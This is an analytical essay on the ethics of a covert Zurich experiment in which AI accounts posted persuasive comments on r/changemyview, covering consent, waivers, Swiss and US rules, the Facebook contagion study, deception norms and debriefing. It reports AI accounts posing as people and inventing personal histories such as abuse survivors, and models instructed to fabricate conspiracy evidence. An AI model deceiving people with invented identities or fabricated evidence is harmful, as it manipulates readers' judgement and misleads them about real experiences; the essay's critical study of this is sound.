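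Some of this cancels out when the study compares AI with people, because both were competing for the same mark, but not if AI comments are unusually good at prompting courtesy. That is quite possible, since Jaidka and Ahmed found that 73% of the released comments conceded something or acknowledged a reasonable concern, which invites a gracious reply.

The rates are also specific to this forum. *Change My View?* notes that its users select themselves for openness to persuasion, and everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments. An 18% success rate among such people gives little idea of how the same comments would affect someone who was reading about football and didn't want to be persuaded.

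The AI accounts also invented personal histories, which the team had allowed in advance. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, quotes instructions in which the team prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" and then told the model that it was "allowed to make up a persona". Trott calls this a transparent contradiction. The invented personas also make the measurement flawed, because the study cannot separate the AI's skill from the advantage of lying. When a supposed rape survivor changes someone's mind about sexual violence, part of the effect may come from the argument and part from the survivor's apparent authority. Most human commenters have only their own lives to draw on, and a person willing to invent a new biography for every discussion might also do much better than 2.7%.

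The use of invented personas can be defended on the grounds that real propagandists lie, so a realistic test of the threat has to include lies. Adding a condition that banned personas would still have helped to show how much of the persuasion came from the invented lives and how much from the arguments. The remedies depend on the answer. If the invented lives were mostly responsible, platforms should concentrate on verifying claims of identity and experience, but if the arguments alone were enough, verification would achieve little. The added condition would also have avoided the feature of the experiment that people later found most offensive.

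Finally, some of the posters may not have been people. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, argue that the study had no controls for bots or trolls and may have tested how well language models persuade other language models. They do not estimate how common this was, and bots would distort the comparison only if they favoured AI comments over human ones. But the team presented its own accounts as proof that AI can pass unnoticed on this forum, and if that is so, it had no good way of knowing whether the posters it was persuading were human.

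### What the released comments contain

Jaidka and Ahmed studied the text of the comments, without looking at which ones earned deltas. They had a language model, Llama 3.3, label each comment for claims about identity, for rhetorical moves and for appeals to common errors of reasoning. Its main results were:

| Feature | Share of the 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Speaker adopts an identity, such as veteran or lawyer | 42.9% |
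| Speaker claims first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Comment cites outside sources, such as laws or studies | 74.8% |
| Comment disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |

If the labels are right, the AI-written comments contained nearly a thousand claims of first-hand experience, all of them false because a language model has no career or childhood. The personas were therefore much more than a few shocking cases that the researchers missed.

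The labels can be trusted more in some rows than in others. Two people checked 400 of the labels for errors of reasoning and agreed with the model's choice about 95% of the time. They were judging labels that the model had already assigned, which makes agreement easier. Jaidka and Ahmed also treat the figure as an upper bound, because they had used the same 400 cases to improve the instructions. For identity, they reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic mistakes.

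Jaidka and Ahmed did no such check of the labels for experience, sources and disagreement on these comments, relying instead on an earlier validation of the same scheme on other material from the forum. Two comments they print as examples of claimed experience, one about school detention and one about the abilities of a ten-year-old, contain no first-person experience in the part shown, though both extracts break off after a few lines. The 64.7% could therefore be well off. The 42.9% is more reliable, and it already represents a great many invented people.

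Jaidka and Ahmed also claim that the accounts "inverted the typical distribution on every dimension" of human argument on the forum. They base this on earlier studies of human comments, in which most people made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. They did not compare the AI comments with human comments in the same threads, which they name as a priority for future work. The contrast in disagreement may mean very little, because direct replies have to challenge the poster's view. Humans who followed that rule would disagree about as often as the AI accounts did (93.3%).

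The archive cannot settle the question about lying either. It does not record which condition or model produced each comment, so researchers cannot tell from it whether profiled users received more comments with invented personas than other users did. Matching comments to their deltas might show whether those with personas earned deltas more often, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not attempt this.

Their paper's abstract also mistakenly describes the experiment as "halted following ethical backlash", an error that could easily spread. According to the main text, the experiment "had already concluded" when people objected, and the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March, after it ended. The other accounts agree with the main text.

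### "Bad science is bad ethics"

Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". The idea is that researchers may put people at risk only in return for knowledge, so a study too weak to answer its question cannot justify even a small risk.

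The principle applies most clearly to the profiling. The team profiled people to learn whether personalisation helps, and got no usable answer. Even if no posts had disappeared, the study could have reliably detected only a gap of about 8 points or more. The team might fairly say that it had hoped for a gap that large, since a study should be judged on what could have been known beforehand. But it could have used the forum's archive to estimate how many posts would disappear, and then planned for a larger sample or dropped the question.

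The comparison with people is harder to dismiss. Unless deletions or effort distorted it more than seems likely, an AI system of this kind did better than the typical comment on the forum. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits what laboratory experiments had already shown. This makes the result more believable but less valuable, because the laboratory experiments did not require deceiving a forum.

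By the team's account, the forum's users never voiced a suspicion that AI was involved. This finding is useful and needs no comparison group, and the flaws in the rates do not affect it. But the team could have learned this without profiling anyone and with far fewer than 1,700 comments.

So Sprumont's principle is a stronger objection to parts of the study than to the whole. The need for secrecy does not excuse the worst flaws, because the team could have left some posts alone, prohibited personas in one condition and reported results for every post it answered, all without telling users. The principle gives a reason to reject weak studies, but it does not make strong ones acceptable. The moderators maintained that even a properly designed study would have been unethical if the researchers had conducted it in this way.

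## Informed consent and the conditions for waiving it

The moderators objected mainly that the researchers had not asked the people in the study for their consent, and a better design would not have answered that objection. How serious the omission was depends on the purpose of consent.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that informed consent underpins respect for persons and supports their autonomy. On this view, consent gives people control over what others use them for. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks even when they are low.

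Consent also protects people from harm, because they know things about themselves that a researcher doesn't. A man who was abused as a boy can decline a study about sexual violence without explaining why. Consent protects trust too, both in researchers and in the places where they work. Dominique Sprumont told Swissinfo that the Zurich team had wilfully broken the rules of people who "build trust in their network based on those rules".

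These reasons usually lead to the same verdict, but they lead to different ones when a covert study is harmless. Suppose the researcher with the car-ban question has her model post one polite, accurate comment in the town's discussion group, under a plain username with no life story. The comment upsets nobody, and nobody ever finds out about the study.

If the purpose of consent is to prevent harm, the researcher did nothing wrong, though she could not have been sure beforehand that no one would be harmed. If the purpose is to give people control, she wronged everyone whose reaction she measured, because she decided for them that they would contribute to her research. If the purpose is to protect trust, the answer is less clear. Members trust the group as much as before, but some of that trust is now misplaced, and most of it would be if many researchers did the same.

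Only the argument from control implies that the harmless study is wrong in itself, but it has trouble explaining why some research without consent seems acceptable. Newspapers test headlines on their readers, and few readers feel wronged. Researchers watch crowds in public squares without asking anyone. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's copy of the main American rules on human research, exempts much observation of public behaviour. Researchers who change people's surroundings and record the response generally need their agreement or a waiver. That difference makes sense if people are entitled to more control over what researchers do to them than over what researchers learn by watching. The forum's moderators made the same distinction when they welcomed observational studies and rejected this one.

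### The American conditions for a waiver

The Common Rule governs research that US federal agencies conduct or support. There is no sign that the Reddit study had American federal money, so the rule probably did not bind the team, but it provides an explicit test for studying people without asking them. Under section 46.116(f)(3), a review board may waive consent only if it finds and documents all of the following:

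- **Minimal risk.** The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- **Practicability.** The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
- **Identifiable data.** If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it without having that information in identifiable form.
- **Rights and welfare.** The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
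- **Information afterwards.** The subjects will receive additional pertinent information after taking part, whenever appropriate.

People who received the AI comments would count as human subjects under this rule, because "intervention" includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. A 2008 letter from an official advisory committee to the US health secretary, published by HHS, gives guidance on most of the conditions. The letter predates the condition on identifiable data, but the other four already applied in much the same words.

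Under the rule, a risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. The advisory committee thought the comparison should be with the daily life of an average person, not that of the particular subjects. By that standard, the researchers cannot defend the study by saying that people on r/changemyview are used to rough arguments. They can still say that average people also hear strangers disagree with them, and that a member of the team read every comment. They also told the forum that their accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, out of about 7,000. That figure is relevant to the effect on the forum, but much less relevant to the risk to a poster who received and read one of the comments.

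On the other side, Hurst said that the study could have humiliated people or triggered painful memories, and that the trauma therapist persona probably meant it was not low-risk. She reasoned that people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, which is debatable, since many people tell friends about them. A better reason is that the advisory committee wanted boards to consider how vulnerable the subjects were, and the team's system had no step for doing so. It filtered out posts that required recent knowledge but did not filter out posts about abuse. Someone who starts a discussion about sexual violence against men is more likely than most people to have experienced it.

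Hurst conceded that an ethics committee might not have predicted the personas. But the planned instructions allowed invented personas, so a board that read them could have foreseen the problem. The study as run therefore probably fails this condition, though a version that used no personas and avoided posts about trauma might have met it.

The condition on identifiable data favours the researchers. Under the rule, private information means information about behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe, or information they provided for a specific purpose and reasonably expect to stay private. Old comments on a public forum fit neither description. The objection is that the team used those comments to guess ethnicity and political orientation, which the posters may never have stated anywhere. The rule covers researchers who "generate" identifiable private information, but it is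 doubtful that a guess made from public posts qualifies. Even if it does, the team could not have tested personalisation without linking each profile to the account that would receive the reply. The team could have dropped that part of the study, and the other two experimental conditions would not have needed profiles.

### When consent is impracticable and when people would refuse

The researchers' best argument for waiving consent is that obtaining it was impractical. They told the forum that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, which is how they would encounter a real propagandist. According to the researchers, the Zurich ethics committee had acknowledged that "prior consent was impractical". The university says the committee recommended informing participants as much as possible. These statements are compatible,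 because a committee could accept that asking first was impractical and still want the researchers to tell people whatever they could.

The American advisory committee accepted this type of argument, saying that a board can find research impracticable without a waiver if explaining its purpose would bias the subjects so much that the results would be meaningless. The research itself must be impracticable, so it is not enough that consent would be difficult to obtain, or that a waiver would be more convenient, cheaper or faster.

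The advisory committee judged practicability by the aims in the study's protocol. If a study aims to measure persuasion among people who don't know they are being studied, consent is impossible by definition. Boards therefore also need another item on the committee's list, a scientifically and ethically justifiable reason why the researchers could not work with people who are able to consent. Lensen, an AI researcher, told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) that no ethics committee in that country would accept the claim that consent was impractical, and that a committee would instead ask how the researchers could redesign the experiment.

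Impracticability is different from the likelihood that people would refuse. The moderators said they would have declined if the team had asked them. Suppose the car-ban researcher asks 200 members of the town's group to take part. If 180 agree but then search every message for signs of a machine, her measurement fails even though almost everyone was willing. If 180 refuse, her method may still be sound, but she doesn't have permission to use it, and going ahead in secret would override the answer they gave her. A reader commenting below Retraction Watch's article argued that an expected refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking.

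Refusals can sometimes bias a study's sample, as the advisory committee noted about some large population studies. But the committee's examples involved existing samples, records and data. The researchers would not be doing anything new to the people concerned, as they would be in an experiment that tries to change people's minds.

Expected refusals also count against a waiver under the condition on rights and welfare. Losing the chance to refuse cannot by itself breach this condition, because every waiver takes that chance away. The advisory committee suggested that boards consider whether other laws give the subjects a right to be asked, whether the waiver could have bad consequences for them, and whether they would generally object if they knew about it.

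Before the study began, the team had evidence that users would object to undisclosed AI comments. The forum prohibited them, and the ethics committee had advised full compliance with the platform's rules. The moderators' rule is an imperfect guide to what every user thinks, but the team had no better evidence that users would accept such comments. The roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement may not represent the forum's almost four million users, because the commenters were a tiny, self-selected share and angry people are more likely to write. Nobody has published a survey of the people who received AI comments.

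The researchers always planned to disclose the study afterwards, and they did tell the moderators. Hurst would also have required them to explain to participants why they had not asked for consent, and to let participants withdraw their data. The American condition is looser because "whenever appropriate" gives the board some discretion.

A study must meet every condition to qualify for a waiver, so a board applying the American test should have refused one for the Reddit study because of the risk and the users' likely objections. The decision would have been harder if the study had posted honest, impersonal comments on a forum with no rule against them.

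### What Swiss law required

The Swiss Confederation's *FCSC Art. 118b* (2024), an article of the federal constitution, requires informed consent from participants in any biological or medical research project, though the law may provide for exceptions. An experiment on political and moral arguments is neither biological nor medical research, so this requirement does not cover it.

The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Research involving Human Beings*, in force since 2014, has a similar limit. It covers research on human diseases, meaning the study of the causes, prevention, diagnosis, treatment and epidemiology of impairments of physical and mental health. It also covers research on the structure and function of the human body, meaning basic research, particularly in anatomy, physiology and genetics. If changing one's mind counted as a function of the body because it involves the brain,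 the law would cover every opinion poll. A study of whether fake survivors' stories distressed real survivors would come closer to being covered, because it would concern mental health.

Swiss law on human research almost certainly did not require the team to obtain consent or an ethics committee's approval. This explains how the committee's opinion could be merely advisory, which would be very unusual for a drug trial. It is still unclear whether the profiling complied with data protection law, which is separate.

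The *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the university ethics committee's rules of procedure, explicitly covers social research. Under these rules, a project is ethically acceptable only if it meets the listed standards. The first is a code of ethical principles from psychology, evidently the American Psychological Association's, which requires informed consent with limited exceptions. The team could therefore have complied with the law on human research and still failed to meet the standards of the university whose approval it cited.

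Later documents also leave much to the researchers. Under the University of Zurich's self-assessment checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the person responsible for a study should complete the form before collecting data and then decide whether to apply to the committee. Under the university's guidance on applications, *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), researchers working outside the canton must find out for themselves whether they need to register the study there too. The guidance was evidently written with physical places in mind, and it is hard to say where an experiment on an international website takes place.

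### What an invitation to argue covers

The researchers also defended the study on the grounds that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. If that request amounted to consent, perhaps the team didn't need a waiver.

Someone who posts on r/changemyview invites strangers to disagree, and that invitation covers a good deal. The poster can't complain that a comment challenged a cherished belief or changed it. This sets the study apart from one that sends political messages to people who were looking for a recipe. The teacher-pay argument in the team's abstract is the kind of argument posters ask for. Whether pay differences cause resentment among teachers doesn't depend on who raises the possibility, and the poster can judge the argument on its own merits.

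AI authorship is harder to include in the forum's invitation. One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it should matter whether an AI wrote a comment, since it is the words that have the effect and everyone on Reddit is pseudonymous. Another wrote that they change their mind online only because they believe they are talking to a person, and that they would become impossible to persuade if AI comments were common. Both attitudes are reasonable, and a forum could adopt either. This forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, so its invitation didn't include them. Pseudonymity doesn't change this, because people can accept not knowing a commenter's name and still expect the commenter to be a person.

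Invented experience also falls outside the invitation because readers can't check a commenter's account of their own life by thinking about it, so they have to rely on the commenter's honesty. Willison quotes an AI account that described a Hispanic wife, her parents' immigration from El Salvador and her relatives' strict views on illegal immigration. The comment seemed to offer at least weak evidence about how immigrants think, but it offered none because the family was invented. Willison, who likes to argue with strangers online, found it "abhorrent" that a research bot's made-up anecdote might have influenced his opinion. Reddit users know that humans lie about their lives too, but knowing about that risk doesn't mean they agree to let someone deceive them.

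Profiling falls somewhere in between. Anyone can read a Reddit user's old comments, and a human debater might do so to find a better argument. But a user who mentioned a first job in one discussion and a local sports team in another did not offer those details to somebody arguing about abortion, still less a combined estimate of their age, location and politics. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that users had consented. This weakens the case for implied consent, since they would have had little need to say so if posting in public were enough.

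Even if the posters had fully agreed to receive the comments, that would not have meant agreeing to the research. They asked for arguments to test their own views, but the team used their replies to compare three AI systems. If the arguments had been honest, the gap between the two kinds of agreement would have been small, and many users might not have minded. It was much larger in the study that took place. Also, only the people who started discussions had invited arguments, but others in the same threads read the AI comments and sometimes answered them.

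### Terms of service as consent: the Facebook study

The best-known attempt to treat an existing agreement as consent is an experiment on Facebook that the journal PNAS published in June 2014. A month later, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, questioned how Facebook had collected the data, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to test whether emotions spread between people through written posts alone. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the main page where users see their friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. It hid some posts containing at least one positive word from one group of users, and some posts containing at least one negative word from another. A word-counting program classified the posts, so the researchers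 didn't read them.

The chance that Facebook would hide any given emotional post ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. A hidden post could still appear when the user reloaded the feed, and it always remained on the friend's own page. Each version of the experiment had its own comparison group, for whom Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Two groups were necessary because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts would remove 4.68% of a person's feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts would remove only 2.24%.

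The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves, about 122 million words in all. These were the changes, in percentage points of all the words a person wrote:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in a friend. The sample was large enough to detect tiny differences, so the results may well be real, though counting words is an indirect way to measure feelings. Hiding emotional posts also made people write less overall, by about 3% when the hidden posts were positive.

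Kramer and colleagues argued that the effects mattered despite their small size. They calculated that on a network as large as Facebook, even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and they pointed to the link between emotions and physical health. Their argument makes it harder to defend the study as harmless. If tiny effects on mood matter to public health when added up across a population, they also matter when researchers cause them in more than 300,000 people, roughly the number outside the comparison groups.

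The paper addressed consent in a single sentence, stating that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outrage that followed focused on this basis for consent and on the lack of meaningful outside ethics review. Cornell's review board had determined that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

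Verma did not retract the paper. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to, and the editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish. Verma was nevertheless concerned that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

That wording is mild, because the authors' claim is indefensible under the ordinary meaning of informed consent. Users who accepted a general data policy learned nothing about the experiment's purpose, procedure or risks, or about any right to leave it. Anyone who had joined years earlier would have been consenting to a study nobody had thought of yet.

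The researchers would have done better to admit that users had not consented and to ask a review board for a waiver, so that somebody outside the project would have had to consider whether to waive consent. They had a reasonable case, because Facebook already filtered everyone's feed, the posts people saw were genuine, and asking first could have changed how people wrote. A board might have refused because the experiment could lower the mood of people with depression, or it might have insisted on telling users afterwards.

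The Facebook precedent gives the Reddit study little support. Facebook could at least point to an agreement with its users about its own product. The Zurich team had no agreement with anyone on r/changemyview, and Reddit maintains that its user agreement prohibited the experiment. The Facebook experiment involved far more people but was less deceptive, because it hid posts written by users' friends and did not invent any people.

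### Substitutes for asking each person

If neither an invitation to argue nor the small print amounts to consent, researchers can look for a substitute that keeps some of consent's protections without revealing the experiment. The substitute closest to ordinary consent is to have people agree in advance that researchers may conceal something from them, without saying what. Under the Common Rule, brief and harmless behavioural studies of adults who agree to take part can be exempt from most of the usual requirements. If the researchers deceive people about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only to subjects who agreed beforehand, knowing they would be misled or kept unaware.

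A debating forum could adapt this by inviting users to join a research pool. Members would agree that some replies to their posts over the next year might be part of an experiment, and that they would learn the details later. They could leave at any time. Because they wouldn't know which replies were experimental, knowing about the research might influence them less than it would in a laboratory, though it might also make them more suspicious of everyone.

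Comments on an open forum also reach people who never joined the pool, and Sen and colleagues note that researchers can't control who interacts with the bots they deploy. Consent from those who did join may be too vague, since someone who agrees to "some concealment" may be picturing a disguised survey question, not a fake rape survivor. The invitation should therefore describe the possible kinds of deception and exclude the worst, even if it gives no dates or details.

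Researchers can also describe the planned study in full to people similar to the intended subjects and ask whether they would agree to take part. This gives a review board evidence on whether the real subjects would object, without alerting them. The Zurich team could have asked users of other debating forums.

Suppose 200 such people read the description and 20 of them (10%) say they would object. The 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. If the forum's users felt the same way, about 106 of the 1,061 posts would have come from people who did not want to be in the study. A board worried about harm or trust might accept that number for a mild experiment. But if consent matters because it gives people control over whether they take part, those 106 posts are a problem, because the people behind the other 955 can't agree on anyone else's behalf. People may also answer a hypothetical question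 differently from how they would feel on learning that it had happened to them. The survey is therefore good evidence for the condition on rights and welfare but a poor replacement for consent.

The philosopher Sissela Bok suggested a more public test, which a reader applied to the Reddit study in a comment below Retraction Watch's article. Some policies need secrecy, so nobody can defend their details publicly beforehand. A government can't publish its war plans for comment, but it can ask the public whether governments should be allowed to keep such plans secret. If the answer is yes, it doesn't have to ask again about each plan. The reader thought the Zurich team could have asked the forum, in general terms, whether researchers might sometimes break its rules and post deceptive comments for research that could help communities like it, but suspected that most users would have said no.

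Public defence has an advantage over a survey because the researchers have to answer objections and may learn from them. It also gives people warning. If a forum openly decided to allow occasional secret experiments, users who disliked the idea could leave before one began and so keep some control.

The comparison with war plans is weaker on authority, because citizens can vote out a government that abuses its secrets, while Reddit users have no such power over a university in another country. Who is asked to approve the experiments also matters, since the wider public might approve of experiments on a forum it never visits.

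Whether people approved would depend largely on how the researchers described the type of secret they would keep. Many people might accept researchers sometimes joining a public discussion without announcing themselves, but far fewer would accept researchers posing as abuse survivors to see whether it changes people's minds. The description has to be specific enough that people would recognise the experiment when they later heard about it, or their approval means little.

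## Deception, false identities and debriefing

Researchers can hide four things from the people they study: that there is a study, what the researchers want to find out, that the speaker is an AI, and that the speaker's story is false. The researchers in the Reddit study hid all four. These deceptions should be judged separately, because researchers can use any one without the rest, and some are much worse than others.

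### Four things a study can hide

The researcher with the car-ban question hid only her purpose from the volunteers who expected to discuss local issues with a chatbot. She hid the whole study from the town's discussion group. She could also hide the AI by telling volunteers they would chat with a neighbour, or give the model a false story about being a shopkeeper whose sales doubled after another town banned cars. Those volunteers would still know they were in a study and could leave.

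In a 2023 article summarised by Swissinfo, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation at two Irish universities, accept that researchers sometimes have to disguise a study's purpose. For example, researchers might present an experiment on fake news as one on news consumption in general, because people who expect misleading information become suspicious and behave differently. But Murphy and Greene hold that researchers must tell people from the start that they are taking part in research, and must get their explicit consent to use the data.

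Hiding the AI poses a similar problem. In *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, a guide to software for such studies, Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) say consent forms should clearly tell participants that they will talk to a language model. They also cite a warning that people who know this may react to AI in general rather than to the conversation. They think researchers who want to conceal the model need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

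A false life story differs from the other three because it misleads people about the subject under discussion. When people don't know a study's purpose, explaining it afterwards corrects their false belief about the study. But an invented account of abuse gives readers a false belief about how abuse affects people, and they may remember the account long after forgetting where it came from.

### The Reddit study with one feature changed

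The four versions below keep the study secret but change who speaks, or what the speaker claims.

| Version | AI passes as a person | False life story |
|---|---|---|
| The study as run | Yes | In many comments |
| Labelled AI | No | No |
| Unlabelled AI, arguments only | Yes | No |
| Human with an invented life | No | Yes |
| Human posting AI text | In part | No |

Labeling every comment "written by an AI" would have satisfied the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. It would also have made the personas useless, since readers would not have believed an AI's claims about its personal history. The remaining objection, that the team experimented on people and profiled some of them without asking, is a real one but would probably not have made headlines. With the label, however, the study could not have shown how people respond to AI that they take for a person.

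An unlabelled AI that offered only arguments would still have broken the forum's rule. The poster would have believed that a person had replied, and might have spent an evening answering a program. This matters most to posters who come for conversation with other people, because they don't get it. Those who only want their opinions tested lose little.

The most offensive feature of the Reddit study, its use of invented identities, had little to do with AI as such. If a research assistant had posed as a man whom a woman abused when he was 15, no rule about AI would have been broken, but the objection would be hardly any weaker. Readers would still have received false testimony about sexual violence, and some would think it worse that a person had composed the lie. AI mattered because it made the lies easy to produce. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, about 657 of the released comments adopted an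 identity. Inventing that many people would have taken a research assistant much longer, leaving plenty of time to reconsider.

In the last version, a student asks a model for a reply, agrees with it and posts it from her own account. The forum's rule prohibits this too, but the deception is slight, like a politician's use of a speechwriter. In both cases, someone takes responsibility for the words, can explain them, and will be embarrassed if they are wrong. In the Reddit study, a researcher read every comment but was screening for harmful content, not vouching for what the comments said, and nobody could have vouched for the life stories.

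Much of what was wrong with the deception was the invented identities, which the team could have dropped without revealing the experiment. How wrong it was to hide the use of AI depends more on the forum. On a site that welcomed unlabelled AI, it would be hard to object to.

### What psychologists and economists allow

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code covers deception in research. Psychologists may deceive people only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive alternative is feasible. They may not deceive prospective participants about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

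The standard is a compromise. Some behaviour, such as conformity, changes once people know that a psychologist is looking for it, so a complete ban on deception would end whole lines of research. The limit on distress protects people from accepting a serious risk that the researchers have hidden from them. The deadline for debriefing keeps participants from believing something false for longer than the research requires.

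The Reddit study does badly under this standard, which matters because the Zurich committee's rules evidently refer to the APA code. The team had an argument for hiding the AI, but the study could clearly have been run without invented identities. It also missed the deadline for debriefing, since users learned of the experiment only from the moderators' post, at least 40 days after data collection ended. There is no sign that the researchers offered individual posters a chance to withdraw their data.

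Permission to deceive also does not include permission to skip consent, which the code treats separately in standard 8.05. Psychologists may skip consent for anonymous questionnaires, observation of natural behaviour, archival research and some studies in schools and workplaces, provided they don't expect distress or harm. They may also skip it where law or institutional regulations permit. The list does not include sending persuasive comments to strangers. Swiss law on human research probably did not cover the experiment, but it is a stretch to treat that as legal permission.

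The APA is revising its ethics code. A 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, applies more explicitly to psychologists' dealings with groups and communities. The task force was due to discuss the current draft at the association's convention in August 2026, according to the APA programme page *Ethics Committee Presents*.

Experimental economists follow a stricter norm that researchers should not deceive subjects at all. They usually define deception as making false statements, not as withholding information. A researcher may keep the purpose of a study private, but may not tell a subject that the other player is a person when it is not. Many economics laboratories and journals enforce this norm.

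Economists object to deceiving subjects mainly because it can reduce the quality of the data. They pay subjects according to the choices they make, and payment guides behaviour only if subjects believe the stated rules. Suppose a researcher gives a woman £5 and tells her that whatever she sends to a partner will triple, and that the partner can then return some of it. If she suspects that there is no partner, her decision doesn't show whether she trusts people. Subjects who learn that one researcher lied may also doubt the next, so the researcher who lies gets the benefit while colleagues bear much of the harm. Psychologists can answer that some questions are impossible to study without deception, and that a good debriefing limits the damage. Researchers still disagree about how much one deceptive study distorts the results of later ones.

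Economists reject lying to subjects, but they sometimes run field experiments on people who don't know about them, and don't count this as deception so long as nobody says anything false. Psychologists sometimes tell volunteers elaborate lies, but they are troubled by secret experiments and normally ask for consent first. The Reddit study was secret and involved lies, so it conflicts with the norms of both fields.

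### Lies that hurt nobody

Both professional rules are mostly about consequences, such as distress or spoiled data. But many people think a lie can wrong someone even if it has no bad consequences. For example, a colleague who wants you to join her at a restaurant might tell you, falsely, that the canteen is closed. You go and enjoy the meal, so you are no worse off. You still have a complaint when you find out, because she used your own reasoning to get you there instead of asking you and letting you refuse.

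This argument, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, applies especially strongly to experiments on persuasion, because they measure people's judgement. A poster who changed their mind after reading a fake survivor's account may have reasoned perfectly well, but from invented evidence. The deception wrongs the poster even if their new opinion is correct and they never learn that the account was fake.

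Psychologists often deceive volunteers, and few people think this is wrong. Goel, for example, told some participants that ChatGPT was a human expert. Friends also lie to each other about surprise parties. If these lies are acceptable, lying alone can't be what made the Reddit study wrong.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the Reddit study. Volunteers for an experiment agree to enter a setting where they may be deceived, much as poker players accept bluffing, and they usually learn the truth within the hour. Some researchers make this agreement explicit beforehand, a practice that *Principle E*, an Athabasca University teaching text on deception, calls forewarning. The users of r/changemyview had not agreed to be deceived, and had joined a forum that banned the kind of deception the study used.

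Whether a deception is mild still matters, because people may reasonably forgive a small lie that they never authorised. Athabasca University suggests that a study is ill-advised if, when outsiders are surveyed about its full plan, more than perhaps 5% say they would refuse to take part. The exact figure is arbitrary, but it is strict enough that a study would fail even if nine in ten people would happily agree to it.

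### What debriefing has to undo

According to Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a debriefing should explain the study and remove any misconceptions and harmful effects left by the deception. In most psychology experiments, the explanation is enough to remove them. For example, a volunteer who thought a test was about memory loses that false belief on learning that it was about conformity.

Debriefing is harder when the treatment itself changed a belief. People often keep a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was false, partly because they have since thought of other reasons for it. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Researchers who have persuaded someone with false claims should therefore retract those claims one by one, then check whether the retraction worked.

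*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. The form did not need to reveal which way the model would argue.

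In the debriefing, everyone whose model had argued for a conspiracy first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a fresh copy of a model, which rebutted each false claim using the full transcript and the instructions given to the first model. Afterwards they rated their belief again. One participant initially thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after the persuasive conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

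The averages show the same pattern. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, leaving people nearly 6 points below where they started. In the second, which used the standard version, they ended about 3 points below their starting point.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show a full recovery. People gave the last rating immediately after a correction, so it is unclear what they believed a month later. Although the average was below the starting point, some people may have remained more convinced than before. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations also increased belief in conspiracy theories that people had not discussed, and raised trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues took their third measurement only for the original theory, so they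 cannot say whether the debriefing reversed these side effects.

Most of those theories were false, so the researchers knew what to correct. Many posts on r/changemyview concern values, and researchers cannot use a debriefing to tell people what to think about those. If an honest argument persuaded a poster that all teachers deserve higher pay, the poster only needs to learn who wrote it. But a poster persuaded by a fake survivor needs to be told that this particular man never existed. A general announcement that AI accounts had been active on the forum would not be enough, because the poster would have to work out which of their conversations involved one.

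The Zurich team knew which accounts it had replied to and could have sent each poster a private message that quoted its comment and identified what was false in it. But some posters may have abandoned or deleted their pseudonymous accounts, and the team would have had no other way to contact them. More than half of the 1,061 posts had disappeared by the time the team counted deltas.

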